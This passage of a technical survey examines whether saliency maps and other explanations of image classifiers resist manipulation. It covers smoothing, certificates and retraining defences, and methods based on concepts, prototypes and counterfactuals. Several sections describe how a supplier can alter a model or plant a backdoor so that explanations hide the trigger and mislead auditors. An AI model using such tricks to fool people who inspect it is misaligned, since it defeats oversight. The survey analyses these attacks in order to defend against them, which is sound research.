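Only six of the studies used medical images. Müller reports that maps usually did not improve the diagnoses of medical experts. In a study by Sayres and colleagues, maps helped doctors when the patient had the disease, but also led them to diagnose it in normal images. A bright patch may make a doctor look again at an image they would have called normal and see disease that isn't there. Famiglini and colleagues found that radiologists looking for bone fractures did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones, though this depended on their experience.

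These doctors' mistakes show that medical training does not protect people from being misled by a map, even when no attacker is involved.

### Can people detect a manipulated map?

None of the experiments above showed people a map an attacker had altered and asked whether something was wrong with it. A direct test may exist elsewhere, but for now we should treat people's ability to detect manipulated maps as unmeasured. Müller's review describes the images used by Folke and colleagues as adversarial attacks, but nobody had altered those photographs or their maps.

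The best-known study of deliberate deception, *"How do I fool you?"* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020), showed that misleading explanations can win people's trust in a model, but its explanations were rules rather than maps. An attacker can write a rule that falsely states how a model uses a feature, for example that it decides on previous convictions when it really decides on race. Someone who sees a false map has to supply the reason herself. The study cannot settle whether this makes maps less persuasive than rules, or more persuasive because people may readily believe a reason they thought of themselves.

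Müller also describes an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which people classified adversarial images of animals that are hard to tell apart. Those who saw maps did worse than those who did not. Müller suggests that people who did not know the animals took the map as a reason to accept the network's wrong answer. Vadillo and colleagues likewise expect observers with less knowledge to be easier to mislead. The experiment does not show that people fail to detect manipulated maps, because Müller mentions no attempt to control what the maps highlighted.

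The most hopeful result, that maps helped people catch a network's errors, may not hold under attack. Folke and colleagues think the maps helped because they showed the network relying on strange parts of the picture. An attacker who controls the map can remove that warning. Zhang and colleagues changed a network's answer while keeping the original map almost unchanged. An observer would then see a wrong answer with a normal-looking map, and might catch no more errors than without a map, or even fewer.

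The age experiment suggests that people would also accept many crude fake maps, at least when the answer sounds plausible. But a random pattern is a poor substitute for a map an attacker has fitted to a particular wrong answer. Nobody in these studies saw a map that highlighted a second object to support a wrong label, or a uniform map over a whole photograph, so the prediction that an expert can be misled only through ambiguity is also untested.

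A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could show several groups the same photographs and the same wrong answers, one group with no map, one with the network's ordinary map and one with a manipulated map. They would need to ask participants both whether they accept the answer and whether they think the map has been tampered with, since the age experiment shows that people can doubt a map and still follow the prediction. They would also need to ask the second question about the ordinary maps, because a person who calls 60 per cent of the manipulated maps suspicious shows little ability to detect tampering if she also suspects 55 per cent of the ordinary ones.

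## Can the maps be made resistant to manipulation?

Several defences make it harder for an outsider to move the highlighting by altering a picture, but most don't protect against a supplier who has altered the model. Some change only how software computes the map, others retrain the classifier, and a few check the finished map.

### Smoothing the explanation

In the two-pixel model $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient map flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1) because a ReLU switches abruptly. Dombrowski and colleagues propose β-smoothing, which replaces each ReLU with softplus when computing the map but leaves the classifier that makes the predictions unchanged. Their theorem on curvature bounds the change in the map in proportion to $\beta$, so a lower $\beta$ gives a steadier map. They find that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well.

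SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the picture. In the two-pixel model, the first pixel's average gradient is the share of copies in which that pixel is still the larger one. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each pixel, the share at (1.00, 0.99) is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.01}{0.1\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.53$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The two kinds of smoothing give nearly the same maps:

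| Method | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| β-smoothing, $\beta = 10$ | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.1 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.47, 0.53 |

Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent for a one-layer network if the noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. A single ReLU with input $x$ has a gradient of 1 when the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average gradient is the probability that the noisy input is positive. For their noise, this probability is $1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$, which is also the slope of softplus. For deeper networks, they have only observed that the maps look alike.

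When the researchers increased the smoothing by lowering $\beta$, the original maps of manipulated photographs reappeared for all the methods they tested. The attack that produced those photographs had not accounted for the smoothing, so the researchers also attacked the smoothed maps directly. The resulting maps did not closely resemble the target maps, and the changes to the photographs were at least as visible as before. SmoothGrad protected the maps about equally well, but it typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network in each direction, while β-smoothing needs one.

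The comparison somewhat favored β-smoothing. For five of the six methods, the attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for 500 steps or fewer, whereas most attacks on ordinary maps ran for 1,500. A smoother problem may need fewer steps, but longer attacks on the smoothed maps might have got closer to the target.

Smoothing also changes what the map describes. At (1.00, 0.99), small changes to the second pixel don't affect the output, yet both smoothed maps give that pixel nearly half the credit. Dombrowski and colleagues note that as $\beta$ falls, gradient maps come to resemble those of Guided Backpropagation and LRP. This should worry users because Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation test.

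### What a certificate guarantees

Even if one attack fails to manipulate a map, a better one might succeed. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) proves a robustness guarantee that holds for every perturbation up to a given size, whatever the attacker knows.

Their method is a variant called Sparsified SmoothGrad. For each noisy copy of the picture, the software sets the highest-scoring values in the gradient map (the top tenth, in their examples) to 1 and the rest to 0. It then averages the results, so a score of 0.9 means that a value was in the top tenth in 90 per cent of the copies.

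Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $\rho$ the size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. If two scores $h_i$ and $h_j$ satisfy

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_i) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge h_j$$

then no perturbation up to size $\rho$ can push $i$ below $j$. A small perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the old cloud overlaps with the new one and no score can change much. The 2 allows for $h_i$ falling while $h_j$ rises. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.03$, for example, a value that scores 0.9 must stay above every value that scores 0.75 or less.

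Levine and colleagues use such pairs to derive a minimum for the top-$k$ overlap. For example, if a map's three brightest pixels are far enough above the fifth-brightest, no pixel from outside the top four can overtake them, so all three must remain in the top four.

The guarantee covers very small perturbations. In their ImageNet experiments, Levine and colleagues calculate it for $\rho = 0.03$ on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255, so an attacker within this limit could change at most 58 of a photograph's 150,528 colour values, each by one level. Ghorbani and colleagues often allowed every value to change by up to 8 levels, a limit about 400 times as large by the same measure.

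The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. With the usual 50 noisy copies, the possible sampling error is so large that two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 for the guarantee to apply. Levine and colleagues therefore use 8,192 copies, and even then the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. They found that the guarantee for ordinary SmoothGrad was too weak to be useful even with that many copies.

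They also tested larger perturbations on CIFAR-10. Because setting values to 0 or 1 leaves an attacker no gradient to follow, they attacked a slightly softened version of their method. It held up better than SmoothGrad and about as well as a variant that averages squared gradients. At these sizes, any protection has only been shown experimentally, and a stronger attack could overcome it.

### Training a steadier network

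Adversarial training tries to make the network itself less sensitive. At each step, the trainer searches for the small perturbation that most increases the network's loss $\mathcal{L}$, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the perturbed picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y; \theta) \Big]$$

Adversarial training protects the predicted class, but an attacker can move the highlighting without changing the class. Levine and colleagues attacked the maps of two networks trained on handwritten digits. The top-$k$ overlap was 58.5 per cent for the network with adversarial training and 57.3 per cent for the one with ordinary training. They got above 80 per cent only by training the network against attacks on its maps.

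*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. A block added near the start of the network blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the unblurred maps. This is meant to damp the fine fluctuations that make gradients vary sharply from one picture to the next. Adversarial training made the saliency maps sparser and steadier under random noise, and the added block made them even steadier.

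A second measure, relative output stability, compares the change in the map with the change in the network's class scores. It gets worse if the map shifts while the scores hardly move, so lower values are better. These are the results for gradient maps:

| Pictures | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With feature-map smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Accuracy (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
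| Clothing | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| ImageNette | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

In this table, smoothing restores only part of the stability lost to adversarial training, and hardly any on CIFAR-10, although the paper concludes that it restores that stability. Other filters did better on ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. Averaging neighbouring cells or taking their median brought the value down to 2.52 or 2.55.

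Accuracy falls sharply. On ImageNette, the network with feature-map smoothing made nine times as many errors as the ordinary one. Yet graduate students who rated maps for clothing and CIFAR-10 pictures reported an average trust in the classification of 2.02 out of 5 for ordinary networks and 3.14 for the adversarially trained and smoothed ones, which were about ten percentage points less accurate. The main stability tests also used random noise, so a network that passes them may still be vulnerable to someone who searches for the worst perturbation.

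Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, did test their networks against such a search. They argue that people look mainly at the brightest few features, so training should keep those features ahead of the rest. Their method, R2ET, adds two terms to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k < j} (I_i - I_j) + \lambda_2 \|H\|$$

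Here $I_i$ is the score of the feature ranked $i$ in the map, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The middle term rewards a wide gap between each of the top $k$ features and every other feature. The last term penalises curvature, which determines how fast an attacker can close the gap. A variant, R2ET-mm, compares only features ranked close to the cut-off.

The attacker had full access to the trained network and tried to push top features out of the ranking. The figures are the percentages of the top 50 features that stayed there:

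| Defence | Pairs of digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 66.5 |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Adversarial training (fast version) | 56.0 | 61.6 |
| Curvature penalty only | 85.2 | 77.1 |
| R2ET | 85.7 | 75.0 |
| R2ET-mm | 85.3 | 78.0 |

Chen and colleagues argue that reducing curvature is not enough by itself. This held on their three tabular datasets, where networks with only the curvature penalty did slightly worse than undefended ones. On pictures, however, the penalty achieved nearly all of the improvement. Softplus helped little on pictures, much less than Dombrowski and colleagues reported, although the attacks differed and the two teams may have used different values of $\beta$. Adversarial training may have done poorly because Chen and colleagues used the fast version, which takes one attack step per picture and which they acknowledge is unstable.

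Their experiments also show that a weak attack can make a defence look more effective than it is. On a dataset of graphs, an attack that maximised the overall difference between two maps left 81.1 per cent of an undefended network's top features in place, while the ranking attack left only 45.5 per cent.

Despite the title, Chen and colleagues do not prove that a top feature will stay on top under attack. They prove bounds on its average lead over a range of nearby inputs. Another theorem limits how many steps a particular attack can need, but a defender would want a minimum number of steps, and the theorem gives a maximum. They report that R2ET retains accuracy. The curvature penalty alone was costlier on a second graph dataset, where it had the steadiest rankings but an AUC 4.6 points below that of R2ET-mm. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random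 negative one.)

### Checking a finished map

A user who cannot retrain the network can still test whether a bright spot on the map stays bright when random noise is added to the picture. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical test for this, called MeTFA, which works with any kind of saliency map. MeTFA makes ten noisy copies of the picture, computes a map for each, and counts how often a pixel's score exceeds a threshold.

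If the pixel's median score over all possible noise were at or below the threshold, each copy would have at most an even chance of exceeding it. The chance that nine or more of the ten copies do so is then at most

$$\frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.011$$

The probability that eight or more copies agree by chance is 0.055, so at the usual 5 per cent level a pixel counts as important only if at least nine agree. The test classifies other pixels as unimportant or undecided. MeTFA can also produce a smoothed map by averaging only the middle scores for each pixel, so that one extreme copy has little influence.

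The level applies to each pixel separately, so in the worst case, where every median is exactly at the threshold, about 540 of a photograph's 50,176 pixels would pass by chance. The method can also be slow, because RISE with 1,000 masks must run the network 10,000 times for ten copies.

MeTFA more than halved the variation under noise in RISE maps of 100 photographs. In another example, an attack had moved an LRP map away from an abacus, and the smoothed map again highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Gan and colleagues report that MeTFA also helps against attackers who adapt to it. However, their statistical guarantee covers only random noise around whatever picture the user supplies, so a false map will pass the test if the attacker has shifted the median itself.

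Users can also compare maps from several methods if they know how much disagreement is normal for untouched pictures. An attacker who knew which methods the user compares could add a term for each method to the search. None of the experiments above tried this with a whole set of methods, but Zhang and colleagues defeated feature squeezing in much the same way.

### A supplier who changes the model

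Suppose a supplier uses the loophole that Srinivas and Fleuret described by adding 1,000 times the total brightness of the pixels in one corner to every class score. The probabilities stay the same, but each score's gradient rises by 1,000 at every pixel in that corner.

Smoothing does not remove the false highlight. The gradient also rises by 1,000 on every noisy copy, so the SmoothGrad average rises by the same amount. Replacing ReLU with softplus does not change the added term, which contains no ReLU. If the corner covers less than a tenth of the picture, Sparsified SmoothGrad gives it a score of 1, and the certificate then guarantees that small perturbations cannot remove the highlight. If MeTFA were applied to the gradient map, the corner would be bright in all ten copies, which has a probability of at most 0.001 if the median is not above the threshold.

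These defences are meant to stop someone from moving the map by changing the picture, but here the model has been changed instead. SmoothGrad resisted manipulation of the model in Heo and colleagues' experiment, but not in Bhalla and colleagues' experiment. Defences that retrain the network do not help a customer if the supplier does the training.

DiffGradCAM subtracts the scores of rival classes, which would remove this highlight because the highlight is the same for every class. More generally, an auditor can compare the gradient map with one from RISE or LIME. Those maps depend only on the model's probabilities, which the supplier's addition leaves unchanged. A supplier who expected this check could build a model that recognises masked pictures and treats them differently, so the auditor should vary how she masks them.

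### When a map ought to change

A perfectly stable map is easy to make. Software that displayed the same map for every picture would pass every stability test in this section, but the map would contain no information about the classifier. A faithful map has to change if the network starts to rely on something else.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual tests measure the network's instability as if it were a fault of the explanation method. The tests compare pictures that look alike to people, even if the network processes them quite differently. In one example, the network misclassified about half of the copies with random noise of up to 0.05 per colour value, and 85 per cent of those with noise of up to 0.06.

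They propose comparing only pictures that the network itself scores similarly. If $F_y$ is the score of the predicted class and $g$ is the map, their measure is

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|_2\big], \qquad |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

A lower value means a steadier method. To find suitable pictures $\tilde{x}$, Kiourti and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network for each original. One part of this network produces pictures, and another is trained to distinguish them from the original. They compared well-trained classifiers with badly trained ones, such as two CIFAR-10 classifiers with accuracies of 83.9 and 56.9 per cent. Their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both, while an older sensitivity measure ranked them differently.

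A consistent ranking is useful but not necessarily correct. The formula does not rescale the maps, so a method can improve its result by producing smaller scores. In their examples, Kiourti and colleagues also set $\delta$ to 5, which allows large changes in the classifier's output. If "dog" scores 10 and "cat" 4, the classifier is 99.8 per cent confident in "dog". If the dog score falls by 5, that confidence drops to 73 per cent, and a good map might well look different.

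Even when a model gives two inputs identical scores, its reasoning may differ. The two-pixel model gives the same output at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), and its gradient map correctly flips between them, but the proposed measure would count the flip as instability.

Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, which is high if replacing the highly scored pixels changes the output more than replacing others. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable but had higher fidelity. The test may favour those two because it replaces pixels with a baseline, and they are designed to measure something close to the effect of doing that. Still, a user who chose SmoothGrad only for its stability might get a less accurate map.

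### Would a perfectly stable map show how a region is used?

Even if a defence stopped every small change to a picture from altering its map, the map could still fail to show which rule the classifier follows. For the X-ray classifier that responds to a lung shadow and a hospital's label, Integrated Gradients would still give each region 0.5 whether the classifier needs both regions, needs only one or adds them up. An auditor could trust that nobody had shifted the highlighting by slightly altering the film, but she could not tell from the map what would happen if the label were removed, because that is a large change and the defence covers only small ones.

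Averaging over noisy copies would not help either. Under each rule, the slope for one region stays constant or changes at a steady rate as the other region becomes more visible, so noise that averages to zero does not change the average slope.

Curvature penalties come closer because they change the classifier's rule. In this example, the curvature is how much the slope for one region changes as the other appears. It is 1 if both regions are necessary, −1 if either suffices and 0 if each adds half, so it distinguishes the three rules. A strong enough penalty would push any classifier towards the third rule, whose gradient map never changes.

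If the gradient is the same for every possible picture, the classifier's score is linear, and gradient times input gives the exact amount that each region adds to the score. The map would then show how the classifier uses each region as well as where it looks, but only because the classifier could do no more than add up separate contributions. A given shadow would add the same amount to the disease score in every film, even where something else in the film shows that the shadow is harmless.

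## Do other kinds of explanation show how a region is used?

Some other kinds of explanation can show how a classifier uses a region, mostly by changing something and recording what happens to the output. For example, the X-ray classifier's saliency map gives the lung shadow and the hospital's label 0.5 each, whether the classifier needs both regions or only one. Counterfactual explanations and experiments on a network's internal features can distinguish these two rules. Concept-based maps and prototypes give more detail about what the network recognised in each region, but they distinguish the rules only in some cases.

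### Splitting a heatmap by concept

A husky's face contains fur, eyes and a dark nose, and an ordinary heatmap does not show which of these the network responded to. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, split the heatmap into several, one for each internal feature. Their method builds on LRP, in which each unit divides its share of the class score among the units below it, in proportion to what they sent:

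$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the share of unit $j$, $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ sent to it, and $z_j$ is the total it received. If a unit with a share of 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes back 4 and 2. Concept relevance propagation blocks every feature map in a chosen layer except one, which produces a heatmap for that feature map alone. The software also displays the pictures in which that feature map contributed most to a prediction, and a person uses them to name it, for example "fur".

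For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary map mostly highlights the head. The separate maps show that the network responded to the head's red spot and black eye, and that the dotted plumage on the body contributed more than either.

Features in the same place can also support different classes. Achtibat and colleagues examined four feature maps that all respond to buttons. In a picture of a remote control, two that respond to round buttons counted towards "remote control", and one that responds to keyboard keys counted against it. In a picture of a laptop, the maps' contributions had nearly the opposite signs. Rudin found this kind of detail missing from the two heatmaps of the husky.

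However, concept maps fail the X-ray test. When each region is either visible or hidden, a small network can compute the "both" rule as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and the "either" rule as $x_1 + x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The formula above gives each region 0.5 in both networks. The maps would be named "shadow" and "hospital label", but their numbers would be the same in the two networks.

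A feature map that responds only when both regions are present could reveal the rule, because its example pictures would all contain a shadow and a label. But the software picks the pictures with the highest contributions, and these might also contain both for a feature map that responds to either region.

Switching features off is more informative. Achtibat and colleagues took a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it and found the 20 feature maps that contributed most in the watermarked area. They set these to zero one after another and recorded the network's confidence. The watermark had helped, but the network still recognised the safe without it. Testing whether the watermark alone would have been enough would also require removing the safe and keeping the watermark.

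Such experiments can have side effects. One of the feature maps that detected the watermark also detected a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so removing it permanently could make the classifier worse at recognizing pumas.

### Relevant subspaces and a test of manipulation

A concept may be spread over many feature maps. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, therefore look for combinations of them. They insert a rotation into the network and immediately undo it, which leaves the output unchanged but lets them divide the layer's activity into subspaces, or groups of directions. The contribution of subspace $k$ is

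$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

where $a$ is the activity of the layer, $c$ describes how the output responds to that activity, and $U_k$ selects the subspace.

Suppose that $a = (2, 1)$ and $c = (1, -1)$. The contributions are 2 and −1 if we split the total by feature map, and 0 and 1 if we split it along the two diagonals. The total is 1 either way, but the parts depend on which directions we choose. Chormai and colleagues have one method that finds the directions with the largest average contribution, and another that finds several subspaces, each important for some of the pictures. For the class "basketball", four subspaces separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

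The division can help correct a classifier's errors. VGG-16 had learned to recognise cartons partly by watermarks in Chinese characters, and one of four subspaces captured these watermarks. Chormai and colleagues added similar watermarks to a quarter of the test pictures that did not show cartons, which lowered accuracy from about 82 to 76 per cent. Subtracting the subspace's excess contribution from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the network's last layer recovered 4.8 points, but it required pictures with artificial watermarks.

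Under certain assumptions, the separate maps add up to the ordinary map at every pixel. This makes them easy to check against the ordinary map, but also gives them the same limits. If one subspace captures the shadow and another the label, each still gets 0.5 under either rule.

Chormai and colleagues also tested whether the split helps against manipulation. They used the map-copying attack by Dombrowski and colleagues on 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers, so that the LRP map of each photograph resembled the map of a random picture from another class. On average, the part of the manipulated map that came from the single most relevant direction was closer to the original map than to the attacker's target, while the complete manipulated map was closer to the target. The rest of the manipulated map contained features of both the original and the target.

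The result suggests that the attack mostly works through directions that matter less to the class. However, it comes from one class, one network and one layer, and the protection disappeared as more directions were included. The attacker also targeted only the ordinary map. An attacker who expected the user to check the most relevant direction could target that too.

### Attacking the examples that define a concept

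TCAV, the method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names, has a different weak point. The user supplies pictures of the concept, such as stripes, and a set of other pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activity in one layer, which yields a direction $v$ that points towards "more striped". The sensitivity of class $k$ to stripes in picture $x$ is then

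$$S = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the layer's activity and $h_k$ computes the class score from it. A positive value means that more stripes would raise the score.

Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered only the concept pictures, not the network or the picture being examined. Over 20 steps, the attack changed each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 to move the network's internal response to each concept picture towards its average response to another set of pictures. If that set is unrelated to the concept, the concept loses its meaning, and "scaly" no longer seems important for recognising snakes. If the set shows a second concept, that concept replaces the first. After the attack moved pictures of corgis towards honeycomb textures, TCAV scored corgis as important for the class "honeycomb".

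The attacker doesn't need the exact network the user is examining. Pictures of stripes altered using one convolutional network also lowered the score for stripes and zebras in another, and in all but one of the tested blocks of a vision transformer. The same alterations disrupted a technique that generates pictures to show what a neuron responds to. Because researchers reuse the same concept pictures, one attack can affect many explanations. Brown and Kvinge also found that random noise in those pictures changed the results, so TCAV can go wrong without an attacker.

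TCAV can pass the X-ray test in principle. On a film with both regions, its sensitivity to the label, like the plain gradient, is positive under the "both" rule and zero under the "either" rule. But the sensitivity would also be zero for a classifier that ignores the label. A user who sees zero could easily conclude that the label does not matter, even though under the "either" rule the label alone is enough for a diagnosis.

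### Models that compare parts with prototypes

Rudin would rather replace a black-box model than explain it. For images, she recommends prototype networks, which classify a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a clay-coloured sparrow in the training set.

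A convolutional network first turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers. ProtoPNet measures the distance $d$ between this list and a stored prototype and converts it into a similarity score:

$$s = \log\frac{d + 1}{d + \epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, for example, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a distance of 1 scores 0.7. For each prototype, the network keeps the score of the best-matching patch. The last layer weights these scores and adds them for each class, as *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes. During training, the network replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture, so that a person can look at it.

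Rudin mainly argues that these comparisons are the model's actual computation, so unlike a separate explanation, they cannot disagree with it. She also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. In one example, a list of three if-then rules predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to understand the results and correct the data made a bigger difference. She reasons that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is probably simple enough to read. She suggests that for some high-stakes decisions, regulators could forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

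A list of rules passes the X-ray test easily, because a reader can see whether it contains "and" or "or". But Rudin's best evidence on accuracy comes from data such as age and number of previous arrests, where each column already has a meaning, unlike a pixel in an image. For pictures, she relies on prototype networks, which she describes as approximately as accurate as the networks they come from and harder to train. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, likewise reports that their accuracy is comparable to that of black boxes on pictures of 200 bird species. However, Chen, Li and their co-authors had to combine several ProtoPNets to match some of the best models, and combining them gives a reader more prototypes to check.

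Birds also suit this approach unusually well, since they have heads, wings and bellies that people can compare. There are no such parts to compare when a classifier separates day from night by overall brightness. Achtibat and colleagues add that models of this kind need special architectures, training or labels, so they do not help someone examining an ordinary network already in use.

When a prototype network does fit the task, an observer can answer the X-ray question from its visible point totals, which a saliency map does not contain. Suppose that a match with a typical lung shadow adds 3 points to "disease" and a match with the hospital's label adds another 3. If "healthy" has a steady 4 points, the classifier needs both matches to choose "disease", but if "healthy" has 2, either is enough.

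The answer is reliable only if the two matches are independent. An ordinary neural network computes the similarity scores, and its response to the label may depend on what surrounds the label. If the label's match becomes weaker whenever the shadow is missing, the reader will wrongly conclude that the label would have been enough.

### A head that matches a stomach

Small changes to a picture can also manipulate the similarity scores. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, trained three ProtoPNets on bird photographs and changed each colour value in the test pictures by at most 8 out of 255. They searched for changes that lowered a prototype's similarity to the place it originally matched and raised its similarity to another place. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head came to match the pictured bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real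 head had received. The predicted species stayed correct. The attack is similar to the one that moved the highlighting from a truck to a cloud, and in both cases the evidence consists of examples without a success rate.

Their other experiment needed no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training pictures of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint traces that people barely notice. The trained networks found strong matches between prototypes and compressed test pictures of those species. When the test pictures were uncompressed, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the birds looked the same. The networks had partly relied on the compression traces, but the explanation did not reveal this, because a prototype shows which two patches match but not in what respect they match.

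Adversarial training and more varied training pictures made the networks more robust but less accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They worry most about medical images, where an absurd match would be harder to notice.

### Birds that look like cars

A supplier can go further and change the prototypes themselves. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, took ProtoViT, a prototype network based on a vision transformer, and replaced each of its bird prototypes with the most similar patch from a collection of car photographs. They then adjusted the last layer to recover some of the lost accuracy. These are the percentages of birds that the networks classified correctly:

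| Network | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

The two larger networks lost 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy with car prototypes, and the smallest lost 6.7. For one picture, the most important reason for the correct answer, "least auklet" (a small seabird), was that the bird's eye resembled a car's headlight.

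Unlike a false saliency map, this explanation is true, because the network does compare the bird's eye with a headlight and add the result to the score. But a comparison can be true without making sense to a person. Baniecki and Biecek argue that the same problem affects ordinary prototype networks, where two bird heads look alike to us and we supply the reason for the match ourselves. The car pictures would make this manipulation obvious, but prototypes from other species of bird would be much harder to notice, and they reduced accuracy no more than the cars did.

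In another attack, they built a backdoor into PIP-Net, a prototype network that they had trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes the network's answer when a trigger appears, here a small patch in a corner of the picture. They trained the network further on copies of pictures with the trigger added and the label switched. An extra term in the loss kept the internal representation of each triggered picture close to that of the clean one, so that the explanation would not reveal the trigger.

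With the strongest of three networks, the trigger changed the answer for 91.0 per cent of the skin pictures, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 87.6 to 87.5 per cent. The explanations differed from the originals only slightly more for triggered pictures than for clean ones. On a ResNet-50, the attack succeeded only 81.6 per cent of the time and lowered accuracy by almost 5 points. In a variant, Baniecki and Biecek let the explanation change freely, so it could point to misleading evidence for the wrong answer.

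PIP-Net does not copy its prototypes from training pictures, so the swap with car patches does not work on it. Baniecki and Biecek consider concept bottleneck models safer still. These models first predict concepts that people have labelled in advance, such as "red wing", and then compute the class from those predictions. They argue that swapping in meaningless concepts would conflict with the labels, and that a person could compare each concept with the picture. This is reasonable, but the experiments did not include an attack on such a model. On the X-ray test, a concept bottleneck model with a linear last layer resembles a prototype network in that its weights show whether both concepts are needed, if its concept predictions can be trusted.

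### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Rudin's example is a rejected loan applicant who learns that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find such changes by searching for a new input $x'$ that minimises

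$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $y'$ is the output the applicant wants, and $d$ measures how far the new input is from the real one. They raise $\lambda$ until the output comes close enough to $y'$.

A saliency map shows how important the debt was, while a counterfactual describes what would happen if the debt were smaller. Anyone who can run the model can check the counterfactual by entering the new figures. Counterfactuals also distinguish the two X-ray rules. Suppose the classifier predicts disease when its score is above 0.5, and each region can only be visible or hidden. Hiding one region is enough to change the answer under the "both" rule, but the "either" rule requires hiding both.

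The user still needs more than one counterfactual. If the film would be classified as healthy without the label, the classifier may be using the "both" rule, or it may be using only the label. To tell these apart, she needs a second counterfactual in which only the shadow is removed.

The choice of $d$ also affects how easy the answer is to read. If the search can fade regions gradually, it might change as few regions as possible or make the total squared change as small as possible:

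| Rule | Fewest regions changed | Smallest squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | Fade one region to 50% | Fade both to 71% |
| Either suffices | Fade or hide both regions | Fade both to 29% |
| Each adds half | Hide one region completely | Fade both to 50% |

The middle column directly shows the difference between "both" and "either". The last column contains the same information in principle, but few people would recognise the rule from the numbers 71 and 29.

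With photographs, the smallest change that alters the label is usually useless as an explanation. A search for the nearest picture that the classifier no longer labels "dog" will probably find an adversarial perturbation, which a person can't see. The explanation would be true but would look like two identical photographs with different labels. A useful counterfactual has to alter something recognisable, such as the dog's ears, so its designer must decide which changes to allow. An explanation that can only move or remove whole objects will miss a classifier's dependence on texture.

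Rudin also objects that, in decisions about people, the smallest change for the model may not be the smallest change for the applicant, because one person can easily pay off $1,000 and another cannot. The model's inputs do not include such circumstances, so it cannot identify the most helpful counterfactual for each person.

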